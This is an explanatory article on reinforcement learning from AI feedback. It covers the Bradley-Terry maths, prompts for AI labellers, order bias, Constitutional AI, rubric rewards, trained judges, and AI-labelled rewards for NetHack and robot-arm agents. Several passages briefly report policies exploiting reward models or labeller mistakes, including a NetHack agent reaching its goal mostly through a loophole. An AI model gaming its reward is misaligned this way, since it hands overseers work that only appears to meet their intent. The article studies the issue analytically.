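# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: AI preference labels and the limits of a single ranking

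## Background: how comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains an AI system with rewards based on a language model's choices between pairs of the system's outputs. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people make the comparisons. Developers use both methods mostly in the later stages of training chatbots, for qualities such as tone, helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody knows how to write as a formula. Researchers have also used them to train agents that play games or move simulated robots.

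### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in a state, which is its situation at that moment. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent picks actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

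Take the Atari game Pong. The state is what the last few screen images show. The actions are to move the paddle up, to move it down or to leave it where it is, and the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. The policy is a neural network that takes in the images and puts out a probability for each move. Early and late rewards need not count equally, so the usual objective is the expected value of

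$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that comes 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point that comes at once.

A language model fits the same scheme, a little awkwardly. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the question plus all the text the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Every token earns a reward of zero until the answer is complete, and then the whole answer receives one number, with no discounting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a coarser description as the standard one, in which the question is the state and the entire answer is a single action that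 ends the episode. Both descriptions lead to the same total reward. In both, one number scores several hundred tokens without showing which sentences were good. Working out which action caused a result is the problem of credit assignment.

### Why people compare two items

Unlike Pong, most tasks have no built-in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write it. A programmer can try a simple function that roughly captures the intention, but the policy will then maximise that function even where it departs from the intention.

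A person could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can do it, which is a problem when the task is controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Written demonstrations are also slow to produce. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer.

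A person who scores items out of ten has to keep the scale steady over hundreds of them. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics. They also tested the two formats without human inconsistency, using a program that knew the true reward to supply a second network with either comparisons or exact totals. In robotics, the network learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. In Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

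A drawback of comparisons is that a preference label records which of two items the labeller preferred, but not by how much. Some projects ask labellers to rate the strength of their preference on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that training commonly reduces the rating to a choice of one item or the other. Training therefore has to infer the strength of the preference using a statistical assumption.

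### From comparisons to scores

The assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item A beats item B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strengths take the form $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ may be any number, positive or negative, this becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

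If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, A's share is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

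Disagreement among labellers makes it possible to recover the distance between two items' scores. The scores must lie close together if labellers split almost evenly over the pair, and far apart if nearly everyone picks the same item. The recovered distances are only as good as the assumption about why labellers disagree.

The reward model is the network that produces the scores. For text, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. For an agent, Christiano and colleagues had the network predict a reward for every step, then added up the rewards in a short clip to get the clip's score. This spread a judgement about one or two seconds of play over the individual steps in it.

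Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the labels become as probable as possible. If the labeller preferred A, the cross-entropy loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers A and 1.31 if the labeller prefers B. Training pushes the scores in the direction that lowers the loss, with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A label that agrees with the scores pushes them apart with a force of 0.27, and a label that contradicts them pushes the other way with a force of 0.73. Over many labels, the pushes balance when the scores match the observed frequencies as closely as any set of scores can.

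A soft label, which gives the preference as a probability $\mu$ that A is better, needs only a small change:

$$L = -\mu \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-\mu) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

Training on a soft label of 0.7 moves the gap towards 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 0.7. If a pair has only one comparison and its label is hard, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps widening the gap. Christiano and colleagues recorded ties as $\mu = 0.5$ and left out pairs that the labeller could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

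### The steps of RLHF, and the one that RLAIF changes

InstructGPT made the procedure standard for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Before training on any comparisons, they trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers, using about 13,000 prompts and demonstrations from a team of 40 contractors. The resulting model was the starting policy for RLHF.

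1. Sample pairs. The policy generates two or more answers to the same prompt. For a game, the equivalent is two short clips of the agent's play.
2. Collect labels. A labeller marks which item is better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked several answers at a time, which yields a comparison for every pair among them. The set covered 33,000 prompts.
3. Fit the reward model to the labels with the cross-entropy loss.
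4. Train the policy. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels at all), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

RLAIF changes step 2 by having a language model, the AI labeller, read the two items and choose between them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term RLAIF, describes the rest of its pipeline, from fitting the reward model onwards, as exactly the same as in RLHF. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the probability that an AI prefers one answer replaces the probability that a human does, and the rest of the mathematics is unchanged.

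Even when people provide the feedback, the policy gets its reward from a model trained on their judgments. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. RLAIF replaces those people with an AI model, so any human opinion now reaches the policy through two learned systems.

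Step 4 usually has a brake. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy it started from. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies' answer probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The reason for it is that the reward model has learned from answers of the kind the starting policy gives. Its scores for very different answers are guesses.

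Another remedy is to repeat the steps, collecting new labels on the policy's current behavior. Christiano and colleagues tested training without these new labels. In Pong, an agent whose reward model was trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

### Where the method came from

Systems learned from human judgements before RLHF took its present form. In an early one, TAMER, a person scored an agent's actions as it went along. Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no ready-made reward existed,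 with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. From 2019 on, researchers including Christiano and some of his 2017 co-authors applied the method to language models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI labels, but only for harmlessness. A model working from a short list of written principles supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, while people still supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Because they mixed the two kinds of label and added a stage in which the model revised its own answers, it was hard to tell how much the AI labels contributed on their own. Lee and colleagues at Google were the first to compare AI and human labels directly, in work that began to circulate in 2023. They found that people liked the results of both about equally on two of three tasks and preferred the results of AI labels on the third.

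AI feedback has since become common. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says many new projects skip human data and use AI preferences or ready-made reward models, though he adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels those companies use for their latest models. For mathematics and code, developers now often use a program that checks the answer. They still use comparisons for tasks where no such check exists.

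### Right labels and a possible ranking

Two different things can go wrong with this procedure, and they call for different repairs.

The labels may be wrong. An AI labeller may misread an answer, favour the longer one, or choose whichever comes first in the prompt. Random mistakes matter less as the number of labels grows, because their effects on the scores cancel out, but the reward model learns systematic mistakes as if they were part of the task. Training then pushes the policy towards answers that benefit from those mistakes. Human labels are imperfect too, so calling a label wrong requires a reference, such as the choices of a particular group of people or, in a game, a known correct order. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than human values in general. In principle, a better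 labeller solves the problem of wrong labels.

Better labellers can't solve the other problem, which is that a reward model gives each item one number and so must rank all items in a single order from best to worst. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the gaps between items to add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Real judgements may not fit these constraints. Among the differences between theory and practice, Lambert lists that measured preferences may not be transitive, so a labeller may prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. Liu and colleagues point to the assumption that all labellers share one hidden scale. If half of them want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted scores for short and long answers will be equal even when every label is accurate, although no labeller rates the two equally.

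Labelling errors and preferences that don't fit a single ranking both appear in the training data as labels that the reward model fails to predict, so the model's accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. Researchers can detect labelling errors by checking labels against items whose correct order is known. One way to test whether a single ranking fits is to have the same labeller compare A with B, B with C and C with A, often enough to rule out chance.

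## Asking a model to compare two texts

The most direct way to get an AI preference label is to show a language model two items and ask which is better. Lee and colleagues published their prompts along with some of the pairs. One pair summarizes a post by a Reddit user who had adopted kittens that caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, and who wanted the adoption fee back. The first summary mentions the diagnosis (Giardia), the agency's refusal to pay vet bills and the question about the fee. The second is two short sentences stating that the kittens have a parasite and that the owner wants to know about getting reimbursed.

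### From the prompt to a soft label

The prompt has up to four parts:

1. Instructions. The plain version tells the model that it is an expert rater of summaries and asks for a 1 or a 2. The detailed version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a manual for human raters would.
2. Examples, which are optional. Each has a post, two summaries and the right answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it.
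3. The pair to label: the post, then Summary 1 and Summary 2.
4. The ending, "Preferred Summary=", after which the natural next token is the answer.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" at that point and rescaled them to add up to one:

$$\mu = \frac{p(\text{“1”})}{p(\text{“1”}) + p(\text{“2”})}.$$

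Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.68 and "2" has 0.17, with the other 0.15 spread over tokens that aren't answers, such as a line break. The soft label for the first summary is then $\mu = 0.68/(0.68 + 0.17) = 0.80$.

Recording only the model's written answer is simpler than recording its probabilities, but it makes a preference of 0.51 look the same as one of 0.99. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies models that mark a single answer as right or wrong, calls the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probabilities. Its formula adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express the same verdict, since a model may write "YES" in more than one way. But the probabilities aren't always fully available. The paper notes that one commercial service reveals them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

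### Swapping the order

AI labellers often have an order bias, so Lee and colleagues ran each pair twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and averaged the results. Suppose the two-sentence summary now comes first and gets 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the longer one. The model has favoured the first position both times, but the longer summary got 0.80 there and the shorter one only 0.60. The longer summary's average is $(0.80 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60$, so the average still favours it.

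A simple model shows what the averaging does. Let $d$ be the labeller's real preference for item A, measured in log-odds, and suppose that coming first always adds $b$ to an item's log-odds. The averaged label is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big],$$

which is above 0.5 whenever $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is. So a constant order bias can't reverse the label, but it does flatten it. In the kitten example, $d$ is about 0.49 and $b$ about 0.90, and without the bias the label would be 0.62 instead of 0.60. With $b = 3$ it would drop to 0.52.

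This works only if the software averages the probabilities before choosing a winner. If it records just the winner of each run, the kitten pair ends in a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the difference on RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from each run, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. Across four models and several formats, the mean of the probabilities was more accurate than the single most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

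### The feedback stage of Constitutional AI

In 2022, Bai and colleagues built their harmlessness labels in a similar way, with written principles in the labeling prompt. They started with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote 140,335. The model that was about to enter reinforcement learning then wrote two answers to each prompt. Bai and colleagues suspected that using this model helped, because the reward model then learns from the kind of text it will score, at least early in reinforcement learning.

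The labeller was a separate model. In the basic version, it was a pretrained language model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Its prompt began with a few solved examples, followed by the conversation, one principle, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and the ending "The answer is:". For each comparison, the software drew the principle at random from a list of 16. One of them is a question about which answer is less harmful, with an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

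The rescaled probabilities of (A) and (B) became soft labels, which led to much better results than hard labels. This was probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. Drawing one of 16 principles for each pair also gave a noticeably more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout. Each label therefore reflected a single principle, and only the reward model's scores combined the principles.

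Written principles are also easy to change. When some of the trained models turned out too harsh, Bai and colleagues reworded principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the behavior seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would require new instructions and a new round of labeling.

In a second version, Bai and colleagues prompted the labeller to reason step by step in writing before it answered. For this they used a model that RLHF had already made helpful, because it reasoned better. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the probability that followed was near 0 or 1 and no longer reflected how close the choice was. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A limit of 20–80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without any limit, the policies learned to give more extreme answers.

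The Bradley-Terry model shows how strong this correction is. A label of 0.97 trains the two scores towards a gap of 3.5, while a label of 0.60 trains them towards a gap of 0.41. After the correction, nearly every label indicates which answer won but gives almost no information about the margin.

Later models have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between two answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict (with the two options scored 0 and 1) was 0.065 when it answered at once and 0.002 when it explained itself first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that, once a labeller has reasoned in text, the verdict token only repeats a decision already in that text. Getting a useful probability from a labeller that reasons requires sampling its reasoning several times and seeing how often the verdict changes.

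Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both these labels and the human helpfulness labels, so its single score combined two qualities judged by different labellers.

### Which prompts agreed best with people

Lee and colleagues tested how the wording of the prompt affected label accuracy, which they measured as agreement with human choices. The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, and each of the three tasks had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human rater had been confident. These were their main results:

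| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Plain, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

With samples of this size, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. Detailed instructions helped with summaries, perhaps because judging a summary is the more complex task. Written reasoning helped a little in most cases.

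Adding examples to the prompt helped only with judging harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples cut accuracy to 69.8%. To check whether a poor choice of examples was to blame, Lee and colleagues ran the plain prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run only matched the 76.1% they got with no example. They suggest that the model could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

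Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaging the resulting probabilities. This usually helps on reasoning problems, but here accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a sampling temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0 (a higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often). They found no common pattern in the reasoning they read, but thought that sampling might make the reasoning worse. For the kitten pair, for example, the model at a temperature of 1.0 praised the short summary for mentioning Giardia, which only the long one does.

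The failure may be specific to their labeller. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain on 438 test questions from averaging over five samples, and a later labeller specially trained to judge gained up to 1.5 points from 32 samples.

Even small differences in label accuracy may matter. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels that were 76.1% accurate and another on labels that were 78.0% accurate, and people preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time. This compares only one pair of training runs, so it's weak evidence about how much accuracy matters in general.

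The best prompt also depends on the model. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o compared answers more accurately without written reasoning (90.5% against 88.6%), while Llama-3.1-8B did better with it (74.2% against 68.6%). Neither model had been specially trained to reason about comparisons.

### Scoring one text at a time

A labeller can also mark each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher mark wins. Each prompt contains only one answer, so there is no order bias. Marking also takes fewer judgments when there are many answers, since eight answers need eight marks but form 28 pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that training a policy took about six times as long with a labeller that compared answers as with one that marked them.

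Numerical scores, however, are coarse. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had a small Llama model rate its own answers from 1 to 10. Most answers received a 7, 8 or 9, and 42.78% of the pairs tied, so those pairs provided no preference to train on.

Token probabilities can also separate answers that receive the same mark. Suppose a labeller gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The most likely mark is 7 for both, but the expected marks are 7.4 and 7.1. Liu, Yu and colleagues used expected marks as rewards. When Wang and colleagues used a nine-point scale and took the most likely mark, GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected marks identified the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

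Whether marks or comparisons are more accurate seems to depend on the labeller. In the same tests, without written reasoning, GPT-4o reached 90.5% with comparisons and 88.0% with marks. The smaller Llama model reached 79.3% with marks and did worse with either form of comparison. Wang and colleagues think that only a capable labeller can make good use of seeing both answers.

Marks also impose a single ranking from the start. Three answers marked 8, 7 and 6 are already in order, so the labels can't contain a preference cycle. Comparisons can record a cycle, even though a reward model trained on them can't represent it.

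### Checklists

A comparison or an overall mark leaves the labeller to decide which qualities count and how much. A rubric spells this out as a list of criteria, usually specific to the prompt, each with a weight. The labeller checks the answer against one criterion at a time, and the score is

$$\sum_{j} w_j\, s_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Take a question about a persistent headache. The rubric might give 3 points for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, 2 for suggesting a safe first treatment and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 4 out of 6. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single comparison collapses all such criteria into one choice, while a rubric shows which ones the answer failed.

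Checklists became a common source of rewards in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that, in medicine and science, they worked significantly better than marks on a plain rating scale and reduced the need for a large labeller. Each question is narrow, so a weaker model can often answer it. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave a labeller a rubric to guide its overall mark. With no special training, Qwen3-14B's agreement with a stronger model's marks rose from 41.7 without a rubric to 60.9 with one, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After they trained it on the stronger model's marks, the rubric made little difference (87.8 without, 89.7 with).

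*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that a rubric is only as good as its criteria. A quality the rubric doesn't list adds nothing to the score. Training also improves scores on some listed criteria more than others. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet.

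Several groups now use comparisons to produce the criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model compares the policy's current answers with those of a control model during training and turns the differences into new criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Both earn a reward when the resulting scores favour the answer people preferred. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts the rubric to each pair of answers. With a large Qwen3 model as the labeller, it scored 90.7% on a newer version of RewardBench, against 84.1% for the best conventional open reward model.

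### Labellers trained to reason

Lee and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model and could only change its prompt. Since 2025, researchers have also trained labelling models to reason before they judge, using the kind of reinforcement learning that works for mathematics. This training requires comparisons with a known right answer. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made 22,000 such comparisons without human labels. For mathematics, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For ordinary requests, they had a model alter the request slightly and answer the altered version, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original.

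The labeller wrote out its reasoning, chose the better answer and earned a reward of 1 if the choice was correct. To reduce order bias, one version of the training presented each pair of answers in both orders and gave the reward only if both choices were correct. Without explicit instruction, the labellers learned to list criteria, write an answer of their own for comparison and recheck the answers for errors.

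The training improved a labeller built on Llama-3.3-70B from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer was objectively correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that people had judged by preference. It seems to have helped the labeller find mistakes much more than it helped it predict which answer people prefer.

Order bias also persisted. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version trained with the two-order reward changed its verdict on 26% of pairs when the order changed. Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train another version that scored one answer at a time, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. This version gave both answers the same score on only 8% of pairs and chose correctly on 57.7%, while the comparing version was right in both orders on 45.4%. With 70 billion parameters, both formats reached 60% on these measures.

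Liu, Yu and colleagues instead began by training small labellers to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Agreement with the larger model's marks rose with the length of the reasoning, from 79.9 with about 43 tokens to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with nearly 1,000. Agreement with another model doesn't guarantee agreement with people, and a policy can still learn to exploit a labeller that reasons well. The extra tokens also require a lot of computation, because a labeller used during training has to judge every answer the policy produces.

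In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues reduce the number of judgments by choosing one answer at random and comparing each of the others with it, in both orders. With eight answers, that takes 14 judgments instead of 56. They also train the labeller on answers from the policy it will judge, with a stronger model supplying the correct verdicts. In mathematics, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter labeller from 70% to 81%. A labeller with 1.7 billion parameters, the same size as the policy, stayed at about 57%.

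## Asking a model to compare two states of an environment

A language model can read a summary directly, but a simulator reports the state of a robot arm as a list of positions and angles. Someone has to turn such states into words or pictures before an AI labeller can compare them, and the labeller can judge only what those words or pictures show. If a description of a game leaves out the player's health, the labels can't depend on it, however the question is worded.

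### Messages from a game

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 in which the player explores randomly generated levels, fights monsters and collects treasure. About 10–20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages as ready-made captions, so they never had to describe the map or the controls to a language model. Their method has four steps:

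1. Collect play. They trained agents to maximise the game score and saved games throughout the training, so that the collection covered both weak and strong play. From about 10 million observations they drew 500,000 pairs.
2. Label the pairs. The labeller was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The prompt asked it to write down what it knew about NetHack and the game's goal, explain the two messages, compare them, and answer "1", "2" or "None".
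3. Train a reward model on the labels. It sees only the message.
4. Train a new agent on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

An answer of "None" counts as a tie. Klissarov and colleagues allowed it because forcing the labeller to choose between two equally uninformative messages adds noise. In one of their examples, the labeller answers "None" when it compares an empty message with "It's solid stone", which appears when the player walks into a wall. In another, it picks a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet over "It's solid stone", with the explanation that the staircase could lead deeper into the dungeon. The choice is sensible, but the explanation is wrong because a staircase up leads to a shallower level.

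The reward model gave high scores to messages about opening doors, moving boulders, going downstairs and killing monsters, and low scores to messages about kicking the player's kitten. It also gave somewhat higher scores to long messages. Opening a door is worth little in itself, but it often leads to something valuable later. Rewarding it immediately makes credit assignment easier, since the agent doesn't have to discover the connection by trial and error.

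An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon to collect points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained only on AI labels killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It killed its pet in about 33% of games, though this varied widely between training runs. The score-trained agent, which gained points by killing its pet, did so in 99% of games.

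Klissarov and colleagues also tried tasks with a single reward for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward never succeeded, even with a standard bonus for finding unfamiliar states. Agents trained on the AI labels made clear progress, with or without the task's own reward. On the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle, agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, though mostly through a loophole. All these results depended on reducing the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game.

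Larger labellers gave better results. The number of labels mattered less. Performance fell only slightly with about 100,000 pairs, but it collapsed with a few tens of thousands.

### Changing the behaviour by changing the prompt

The usual prompt included one sentence advising the model to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. To steer the agent, Klissarov and colleagues replaced this sentence with two, one on what to prefer and one on what never to prefer. For a gold collector, for example, they told the model to prefer agents that collect gold and never to prefer those that fight or go deeper. They then relabelled the same pairs and trained new agents.

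Compared with a prompt that gave no advice, the gold prompt led to 106% more gold (95% confidence interval 64–157%), the combat prompt to 150% more kills (140–161%) and the staircase prompt to 17% more descents (9–26%). The combat prompt's two sentences did not exclude attacks on the agent's own pet, and the prompt also raised the scores of messages about such attacks, which had been among the lowest under the usual prompt.

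As with the written principles of Constitutional AI, changing the goal required no new human labels, but it did require half a million new AI labels and a new training run.

### Written descriptions and coordinates

Most environments don't produce captions. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, described states in short sentences and used the four-part prompt of Lee and colleagues. One of their tasks is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The prompt runs roughly as follows:

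1. Instructions. They describe the cart and the pole and explain that the goal is to keep the pole upright.
2. A solved example. The pole first leans slightly to the left and moves left. In the next state it stands upright and moves right. The answer is that this was a good transition, because the pole is now vertical.
3. The pair to label. The pole first leans 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to the right and moves left. It then leans 0.1 radians (6 degrees) to the right and moves right.
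4. The ending, which asks whether the move from the first state to the second is a good transition.

"Yes" therefore means that the second state is better. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues define "Yes" as a preference for the first state, and software that applied that definition to answers from this prompt would reverse every label. The labeller also has to weigh position against motion, because the pole is much closer to upright in the second state but is now moving away from it.

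Unlike Klissarov and colleagues, who compared messages from unrelated moments, Lin and colleagues compared consecutive states, so each label is a judgment of what the agent has just done. This suits their reward, which is the change in score from one state to the next. They used 2,500 to 6,000 pairs for small puzzles with keys and locked doors, and 1,000 for each simulated robot.

The choice of what to compare can distort the goal. For a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling, Lin and colleagues prompted the labeller to compare the robot's speed in the two states. The weaker labellers then encouraged the robot to go faster rather than just move forward, and Lin and colleagues think this is why the resulting policies were worse.

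Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, gave the labeller raw coordinates instead of sentences. Their tasks came from Meta-World, a widely used set of exercises for a simulated robot arm. They represented each attempt by the positions of the gripper, the object and the target at each of ten steps. In the prompt, they explained these lists, asked whether the two attempts differed in how well they achieved the goal, and requested an answer of 1, 2, or 0 for "unsure".

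Coordinates keep precise distances and show the direction of movement, but the labeller has to work out the geometry. The comparisons are hardest early in training, when nearly every attempt fails. In one pair from a button-pressing task, the arm drifts upwards in the first attempt and backwards to the left in the second, and it isn't obvious which is closer to pressing the button.

### Asking in both orders

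Like Lee and colleagues, Tu and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders. They kept the label only if the same attempt won both times, instead of averaging the answers. On four tasks, this removed 34–38% of the pairs.

They also tried keeping the conflicting pairs as ties, with a label of 0.5, but discarding them worked better. This is probably because a tie trains the reward model to give both attempts the same score, while conflicting answers may only mean that the labeller couldn't tell the attempts apart.

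Lin and colleagues asked the model the same question repeatedly and used the share of answers favoring each state as a soft label. This can't reveal an order bias if the two states always appear in the same order.

Discarding pairs leaves the reward model less to learn from, especially early on. Tu and colleagues made up for this by asking the labeller to write a better attempt, as a new list of coordinates from the same starting point. They labelled this imagined attempt as preferable to the better of the two real ones, without asking for another comparison. The movements didn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model learned from them. On the four tasks where they tested the parts of the method separately, leaving out the imagined attempts clearly lowered the success rate.

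All the queries for one training run cost about $2.19 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The larger GPT-4o gave better labels but cost about 20 times as much per token.

### Comparing two images

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge a camera picture directly. Yufei Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, RL-VLM-F, in 2024. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, give the two prompts they used to reproduce it, each of which takes a separate model call for every label. The first prompt asks the model to describe each image and say whether the images differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second includes the model's answer and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no meaningful difference.

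The images come from the agent's own experience, and labelling continues as the agent reaches new states. Klissarov and colleagues, by contrast, finished labelling before they trained the new agent, so their reward model had to generalise to any message missing from the collection.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) reduced the query to a single prompt. The model describes what the images have in common, explains how they differ with respect to the goal, and ends with the label in a fixed form. Müller and Kudenko used two open models, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, that were small enough to run on one graphics card. These were the smallest versions that reliably followed the format. With 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, a run of a million steps takes about 5,000 comparisons and requires no payments to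 a model provider.

The second step may not be worth adding. Katkuri and colleagues compared two-step and one-step queries on three Meta-World tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller. The two-step query led to success rates of 92%, 39% and 28%, and the one-step query to 89%, 39% and 38%. With five training runs per task, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Checking both orders can also reject most pairs when the labeller is a small model. Müller and Kudenko had the larger of their two models compare 100 images of a window-opening task in every possible order, and it chose the first image in only 639 of 10,000 comparisons. A pair passes the check only if the model picks the same image in both orders, which means choosing the first position once and the second position once. At most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images (13%) could therefore have passed.

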